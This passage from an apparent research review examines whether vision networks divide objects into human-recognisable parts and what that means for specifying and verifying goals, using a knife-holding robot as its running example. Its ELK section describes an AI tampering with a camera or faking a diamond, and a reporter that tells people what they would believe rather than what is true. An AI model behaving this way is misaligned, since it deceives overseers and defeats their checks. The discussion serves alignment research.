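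Agreement with people on fine distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, did not predict legibility (correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.26). Relying on the same image regions as people made little difference either. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports the same contrast between coarse and fine judgements, but it is hardly independent evidence, because it uses the same click task and all three researchers co-wrote the larger study.

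Networks can reach coarse agreement with people without detailed training labels. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks to sort ImageNet's photographs into a few broad classes. To define the classes, they found the directions along which an existing network's vectors for the photographs varied most, then split the photographs at the median along each direction, so three directions give eight classes. Networks trained on as few as eight classes agreed with the THINGS judgements better than the same design trained on 1,000 categories, and better than CLIP or DINOv3. If coarse agreement makes features legible, these networks should have unusually legible features, but no one seems to have tested this by giving people the click task with them.

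A network that agrees more closely with people about how objects relate may not have more legible features. In a stricter test of agreement, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, 2025) tried to match each THINGS object in the human data with the same object in a network, using only the distances between objects and no names. Self-supervised models matched individual objects no better than chance, although they matched objects to the right broad category more often than chance. CLIP models did best, matching up to about 20% of objects correctly. Yet CLIP's features were less legible than those of the supervised ViT-B.

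These judgements are also about whole objects, so a person and a network could agree that a horse is more like a dog than a car but still divide the horse into different parts.

### Heatmaps, autoencoders and automatic judges

The click scores depend on the method used to make the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with HSIC heatmaps instead of RISE ones, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. All the scores dropped, unsurprisingly, since participants had learned each feature from RISE heatmaps. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom, so their low ranking is better supported than the general claim that newer networks are less legible than supervised ones.

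The choice of SAE mattered less. The researchers trained a second SAE for each network from a different random start, and between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close match in it. Counting only the matched features changed each network's click score by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised networks stayed ahead. But each SAE left 10% to 29% of the variation in its network's activations unexplained, and the tests cannot show whether people would understand the unexplained part.

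Testing people is slow, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts one from work on language models. A captioning model describes each square of a four-by-four grid over an image. A language model uses these captions and the feature's activations to guess what the feature stands for, then predicts the feature's activations in other images from their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

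Chiaburu and colleagues compared this score with the performance of 16 people who did a similar task for two features, one for branches and one for water. The score and human performance correlated at 0.62 over 14 images (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Across 27 combinations of SAE, network and dataset, the score did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of SAE quality. No automatic score has yet been shown to be able to replace human tests. Chiaburu and colleagues also note that a low score may reflect poor captions rather than an illegible feature.

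### Whether legible features are parts

Focal features may be easier to interpret because they respond to something like a part. An eye or a wheel gives people a definite place to click and has a short name. But a focal feature could also respond to a small object, a texture or a piece of outline, and Colin and colleagues did not test how many of their features responded to parts.

A high click score does not show that a feature stands for a part. If a feature covers a whole dog, a click almost anywhere on the dog may score well. The task also does not test boundaries, because a click well inside a feature's area scores well wherever that area ends.

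The descriptions distinguish parts from wholes only weakly. In one example from the paper, "stingray's bulging eyes" had a plausibility of 0.29 on the small crops, only about 0.03 higher than plain "stingray" (0.261). On full images, the two scored the same. A fairly high score therefore doesn't show that people recognised the part.

Researchers could test the link directly by running the click task on PartImageNet photographs and measuring how well each feature's heatmap matches the part masks. They would then compare features that match a part with equally focal features that cross part boundaries. If people understand features better because they match parts, and not just because they are focal, the features that match parts should have higher click scores.

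## What shared parts would and would not do for specifying and verifying goals

Suppose someone tells a household robot to hold knives only by the handle. The person has a concept of a handle, but the robot's vision network represents the knife as a set of vectors, one for each patch of the camera image. Before the robot can follow the instruction, its designers or its training must connect the word "handle" to something the robot computes.

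Shared parts could make goals easier to specify and verify. People state goals in their own concepts, but a system chooses its actions using its own representation, so someone has to connect the goal to that representation. If the network already separates handles from blades, the designers only have to find the right feature and check that it picks out handles. If the network groups the handle with the lower half of the blade, they have to build a translation, which will be harder for a person to check.

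### Goals that lose their meaning

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early version of this argument. The paper considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, which gives a value to every state that the agent's model of the world can represent. A programmer can write such a function by hand only if they understand the model. Programmers usually understand a model that someone designed, but they may not understand one that the agent learned. If the agent adopts a better model, its goal may no longer refer to anything, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

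The paper works out a translation for a small case. An agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that there are five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A program searched for maps in both directions between the old and new squares that would let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. In the best of ten runs, the ends mapped to the ends, and the second and fourth new squares mapped to the second and third old ones. The middle square was split about equally between the second and third old squares.

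The goal of standing at the right-hand end therefore carries over exactly. A goal of standing on the third of the four old squares does not, because the fourth new square would be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5. The ends carry over well because the agent can see when it has reached one. Parts are probably similar, in that two ways of dividing a knife will usually agree that the middle of the handle belongs to the handle, but may disagree about the centimetre where it meets the blade. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, so it is also far from practical use.

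John Wentworth describes the human side of the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of others. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world, inferred from sense data instead of observed directly. People also care about how these things really are, not just their own estimates. If an AI system asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures, they will rank a world low if they notice mass graves in a news photograph, but they won't mark down a world where nobody photographed the graves. The system may learn that they want killings kept out of the news. A robot that learned the knife rule from people's ratings of photographs could similarly learn to avoid grips that look wrong in photographs.

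Some latent variables in people's models of the world correspond to nothing real. A person may want ghosts to be happy, for example, but there are probably no ghosts. The concept of a tree, by contrast, refers to a pattern that even an alien could recognise, because examining one tree reveals something about others. Wentworth concludes that an AI system may predict poorly if it uses the human model of the world, but that the things people care about may not be defined in a better model. Studies of parts can show whether a network represents handles or fins without being taught about them.

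### Two translators that agree in training

A translation can be right in every case people check and still be wrong in the cases that matter most. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor within the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, or it could not predict the video. The problem is how to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state.

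People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. A reporter trained on those answers could become a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in training, but they differ when a plan fools people. If the human answers contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

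The same could happen with the knife. Suppose people label photographs that clearly show where the robot's fingers are. A direct translator would report where the fingers are, and a human simulator would report where a person would think they are. The two could disagree whenever the gripper hides where the handle ends.

Shared parts could make training more likely to produce a direct translator. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people draw conclusions, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues object that these definitions could get longer as the predictor's model moves further from the human one, for example from solid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields, and that at some point the simulator would be simpler than the translator.

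Researchers can estimate how long a part's definition is. Fong and Vedaldi found that using about eight of AlexNet's filters worked best for marking out a part, so those definitions are short. If a network spread "handle" across hundreds of features for dark surfaces, kitchens and the left side of objects, the translator would lose much of its advantage.

Shared parts would still solve only some of the problem. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches too messy for people to describe as a difference in concepts. They say they don't know whether matching the two sets of concepts accounts for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. For example, shared parts would not help if the predictor contained a process that pursues goals of its own, which it might.

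Other ways of favouring the translator have also had problems. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend strongly on the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then depend on the state without reporting what the state represents.

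### The knife rule as a specification

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to give quantitative guarantees for systems that could do serious harm. Their approach uses a world model to predict the effects of the system's outputs and a safety specification to define which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

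They rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which covers everything people might want. At level 4, a specification is a logical formula, but neural networks supply the meaning of some of its terms. The knife rule could take this form:

for every time t, if the robot is gripping a knife, then Contact(t) ⊆ Handle(t)

The goal "hold the knife only by its handle" can be written as Contact(t) ⊆ Handle(t), where Contact(t) is the area of the knife that the gripper touches at time t and Handle(t) is the area that a network labels as handle. A verifier might prove that the robot always obeys this formula. But the proof would only show that the gripper stays inside the labeled area, so the guarantee is only as good as the match between that area and what people call the handle.

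The patch size of a vision transformer limits how close this match can be. Suppose a 30 cm knife with a 12 cm handle spans a row of 32 patches, so that each patch covers about 0.94 cm. Counting from the handle end, the boundary between handle and blade falls inside the 13th patch, which runs from 11.25 to 12.19 cm. If the network labels this patch as handle, the robot may touch 0.19 cm of the blade. If it labels the patch as blade, the robot can't use the last 0.75 cm of the handle. When the knife's proportions are unknown, the boundary could be anywhere in the patch, so its position is uncertain by up to 0.94 cm even if the network labels every other patch correctly.

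The rule therefore needs a margin. If the gripper has to stay out of the last patch that the network labels as handle, it can use either the first 11.25 cm or the first 10.3 cm, and both stop short of the blade. The designers should set the margin in patches instead of centimetres, because the length that a patch covers varies. From twice as far away, the knife spans 16 patches, and each covers almost 1.9 cm. At the original distance, with the knife at 45 degrees to the grid, a patch can cover up to 1.3 cm of the knife's length. One patch may also be too small a margin, because vectors near a boundary tend to resemble more than one part.

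More detailed images would not remove all the uncertainty, because people don't always agree on what a handle is. Many kitchen knives have a bolster, a thick piece of metal between the handle and the blade. Some people would count it as part of the handle and others would not.

Part labels settle such questions by convention. Where possible, *PartImageNet++ Dataset* takes its lists of parts from the online database Wikidata, which divides a hammer into a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. For other objects, the researchers asked volunteers which parts mattered to them. They also aimed for three to eight parts per object. A maraca has only two obvious parts, a head and a stick, so they divided the stick into a joint and a handle, partly to reflect how people grip it. A robot that learned from these labels might not hold a maraca by the upper part of its stick, which many people would consider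 part of the handle.

For the knife, a stricter rule can avoid the disagreement. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative specifications, which rule out some safe actions in order to rule out all the unsafe ones. Such a rule could limit the robot to the half of the handle furthest from the blade, which everyone would call handle. This works because people disagree only about where the handle ends.

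### What testing can prove

If the designers cannot formally prove that the robot follows the rule, they can test it. Suppose it picks up knives in 300 independent trials and never breaks the rule. If it breaks the rule with probability p each time, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.0099. The designers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the robot breaks the rule less than about 1% of the time.

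That is a weak guarantee for a kitchen. A robot that picks up a knife 20 times a day and breaks the rule 1% of the time would break it every five days on average. The designers would need about 30,000 trials without a violation to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

The trials also have to be independent. If the designers use only ten knives, and success depends almost entirely on the knife, then 300 trials amount to little more than ten. Ten successes in ten trials would show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

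Even independent trials give evidence only about the conditions in which they took place. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing a human driver to step in probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. We can be only about 63% confident in this bound, since a car that averaged exactly one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing the test. They add that people might drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, which would make the test results out of date. A new set of knives could do the same to the robot's test results.

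Shared parts could make testing more efficient. If the robot's controller relies on a feature for handles, the designers can test separately whether the feature marks handles correctly and whether the gripper stays within the marked area. Photographs of 30,000 different knives are much easier to collect than 30,000 grasps. If the feature is wrong at most 0.01% of the time and the gripper leaves the marked area at most 1% of the time, the robot breaks the rule at most 1.01% of the time. This works only if the photographs resemble what the robot's camera will see and the designers are right about what the feature stands for. People can be confident about what a feature stands for and still be wrong.

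A second safeguard could reduce the risk much further. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and fail independently, they fail together at most once in n² cases. Suppose the robot also had a touch sensor that could tell metal from wood or plastic. If the handle feature and the sensor each failed independently once in 100 grasps, both would fail together only once in 10,000. But a knife made from a single piece of steel could make both fail, since its handle looks and feels like its blade. The failures would then not be independent, and both could fail together much more often.

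### Doing without shared parts

Designers can train a translator on labelled photographs, so the robot's network doesn't have to divide knives into human parts by itself. The translator works as long as the network's vectors contain enough information about handles. Klotz and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained on labels matched bird attributes much better than any of their sparse autoencoder features did. For an object as common as a kitchen knife, a trained translator may be enough.

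The translator can fail on unusual objects. If every knife in the training photographs has a dark handle and a shiny blade, the labels fit "handle" and "dark end" equally well. The translator might then mistake the blade for the handle on a knife with a white handle and a black blade. It might also learn to look for the end opposite the point, which would fail for an ulu, an Inuit knife with a handle above the middle of a curved blade.

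A network that already has a handle feature might do better, because designers would only have to choose that feature instead of learning a new combination of many numbers. Ideally, 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one feature from a dictionary of 16,384 (2¹⁴). With so little left to learn, there are fewer ways to learn the wrong rule. But the network's feature may be narrower than the human concept, like the feature that responded mainly to the windows of business jets. Researchers could test which approach is more reliable by giving both the same few labels and comparing them on ulus and other unusual knives.

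Another option is to avoid the word "handle". Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole self-driving car even when they can't define correctness for its object detector. Similarly, designers could require the gripper to stay at least 2 cm from any sharp edge, and measure the edges with a depth sensor. This rule would cover knives with no clear handle. But it is a proxy for what the person wanted, and a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy a proxy may find some that don't give the person what they wanted. If the person also wanted the robot to offer knives handle first, the distance rule would not ensure that.

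### Whether the world supplies the concepts

Specifying and verifying goals would be easier if most learning systems ended up with the same concepts anyway. Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) and divides it into three claims. First, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters for predicting distant events, as the angle of a gear is enough to predict the rest of a gearbox. Second, these summaries are the concepts that people use. Third, a wide variety of learning systems will learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth proposed testing the hypothesis by calculating such summaries in detailed simulations, then training different systems on the simulations to see what they learn.

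*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) later proved under what conditions one agent can be certain that its concepts translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything the observations have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. This condition is called mediation. Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers can also be determined from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. This second condition is called redundancy, and a variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

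For example, suppose the observations are two small patches from a picture of a bicycle. Each shows the frame's colour and some specks of dirt, and the dirt in one patch is unrelated to the dirt in the other. The colour is a natural latent, since either patch reveals it and the patches have nothing else in common. If Alice's variable is the colour and Bob's is the colour plus the dirt in the first patch, Alice can compute hers from his. If they swap variables, she can't, because the colour doesn't determine the dirt.

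The theorem guarantees that when two agents both use natural latents, each can compute the other's, but they may still divide the information into different parts. For example, suppose one network has a unit for legs and a unit for wheels, and another has units for their sum and their difference. Each network's units can be computed exactly from the other's, even though the second network has no unit for legs alone.

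The position of a boundary is also harder to fit into this framework than a colour. A patch from the middle of a knife's handle shows what the handle is made of but not where it ends, so the boundary does not satisfy redundancy for such patches. Two photographs of the whole knife would both show the boundary, but they would also share the rest of the knife's shape, so a natural latent for them would have to include that shape. Both agents could then represent the same shape and still divide it in different places.

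The theorem also assumes that the agents agree on predictions and on how to separate the observations, and Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critique of this research programme, distinguishes the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematical description captures them. The part studies tested only the first, since they did not measure mediation or redundancy.

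The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from networks that learned without part labels, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, which distinguish many parts of birds and fish. The geometry of objects also gives a reason to expect such matches, independent of human psychology. The creases behind the minima rule come from the way solid bodies meet, so any system that learns about solid objects could benefit from detecting them.

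The best evidence against the idea that parts are natural for a wide variety of systems is how much networks differ from one another. MPAE agreed with human part labels far better with DINOv2's features than with CLIP's or SAM's. Clustering DINO's features also failed almost completely on faces, which people divide easily.

The matches may also come from the training data, since people took the photographs, framed them and decided which to collect. A comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly argues that a system that has to predict a picture's English caption will tend to learn the concepts of English. The cause of the match makes little difference if the network and its users only need to agree about ordinary photographs. It matters more for a robot that learns mainly from touch or depth sensors, because people would not have shaped its data in the same way.

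The same comment distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that short summaries are enough for many predictions, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one natural set of such summaries. The evidence from parts fits the first, weaker hypothesis much better. A reply defends the second by arguing that natural abstractions are separate from each other, with nothing in between, so pointing roughly at one is enough to identify it. This would explain how people learn words from a few examples. But a handle with its bolster and a handle without it are very similar concepts, and both are useful. Fel and colleagues' continuous block for hands also suggests that some parts may not be separate in this way.

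### From handles to harm

Even if networks and people agreed perfectly about handles, that would be little evidence that they agree about concepts such as harm or consent. A handle is a region of an object, so people can label it in an image and score a network against their labels. They can't label consent this way, because it depends on what a person understood and whether they could have refused. Two videos of someone signing a contract could be identical even if the signer had been threatened in only one case.

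Harm is difficult for similar reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about some cases even when they know the facts. The rule could instead forbid advice that the system believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to find out what the system believes, which Christiano and colleagues were trying to develop.

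The conservative approach that works for handles is also less useful for a chatbot. The robot loses little by avoiding the half of the handle nearest the blade, but a chatbot that avoided every topic on which advice might do harm could not discuss medicine, money or law.

Another comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives a reason to expect less agreement about such concepts. A concept is more likely to be natural if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, as "tree" does. Human ideas of justice probably also depend on social instincts that evolved through a long and partly accidental history, which an AI system doesn't share.

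Theoretical work has done little to close this gap. According to *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, Wentworth and Lorell very rarely discuss concepts such as friendship, loyalty or goodness. The post proposes test cases that include balls, oranges, dogs, monogamy and consciousness, but by its own account it doesn't yet cover parts and how they combine.

In the comments, one reader doubts that even "chair" is a natural concept, because chairs vary so much in shape and are alike mainly in that one person can sit on them. The same doubt applies to handles, which people define partly by their use for grasping. Another reader asks whether an ant trap is dishonest. It deceives ants, but most people wouldn't call it dishonest because they don't see ants as partners in communication. The reader worries that a system far more intelligent than people might see people the same way.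 It could then share the human concept of honesty without considering itself bound by it when dealing with people.

Models trained on text may represent harm and consent much better than vision networks do, since people write about both at length. But that claim needs separate evidence, and researchers can't test it against outlines drawn on photographs.

### Training with part labels

If a network doesn't divide objects as people do, developers can try to teach it. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* collected part labels for 100 images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, reusing existing labels for 90 of the categories. A segmentation network trained on these labels then labeled the parts in the remaining images. More than 90% of the part labels for ImageNet's 1.3 million training images therefore came from this network and include any mistakes it made.

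They then trained a classifier called MPM on both kinds of label. MPM is a standard recognition network with extra layers attached to its intermediate stages. Training these layers to predict the parts pushes the intermediate representation to contain information about those parts. The extra layers add no computation when the network classifies new images.

The researchers combined this with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to cause mistakes. MPM resisted such attacks better than strong networks trained without part labels, including kinds of attack absent from its training. It also handled common kinds of image damage and several sets of unusual images better, and matched human vision more closely. In separate experiments, part labels helped other networks outline whole objects and learn new categories from a few examples.

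These improvements don't show that MPM recognises objects by their parts. A part mask also shows a network where the object is, and that alone could make it less dependent on the background. About 46% of the newly labelled images have only one or two part masks, which may give the network little more information than an outline of the object would. The annotators treated animals that are hard to divide, such as flatworms, as a single part. A fairer comparison would be to train the same network on outlines of whole objects, or on regions that cut across the human parts. If the human parts gave better results than both, the improvement would have to come from how they divide the object.

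Even then, MPM might not use the parts to choose its answer. The layers that predict parts sit beside the main path through the network, so the answer doesn't have to pass through them. The intermediate layers could represent wings and heads accurately while the final layers relied mostly on texture. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in a model that still counted four rings in an altered Audi logo even after they gave it a finer view.

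ROCK, an earlier model by Li and colleagues, ties its answers more closely to parts. As *PartImageNet++ Dataset* describes it, ROCK first divides the image into parts and then chooses a category using only the predicted parts. But those predictions may depend on other areas of the image, since information from them can leak in before the network outputs any parts.

ROCK's resistance to attack is also uncertain. Many attacks calculate how small changes to each pixel would affect the answer, and one step in ROCK prevents this calculation. These attacks may therefore fail even when small changes could make ROCK give the wrong answer. Li and colleagues also tested ROCK only on small datasets suited to part-based models.

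Part labels might still help the knife robot's designers by giving them a handle prediction to inspect. But the designers would have to check that changing the prediction moves the grip, and that the prediction stays on the real handle when, for example, wood-patterned tape covers the blade. They would have to repeat both checks whenever they retrained the network.
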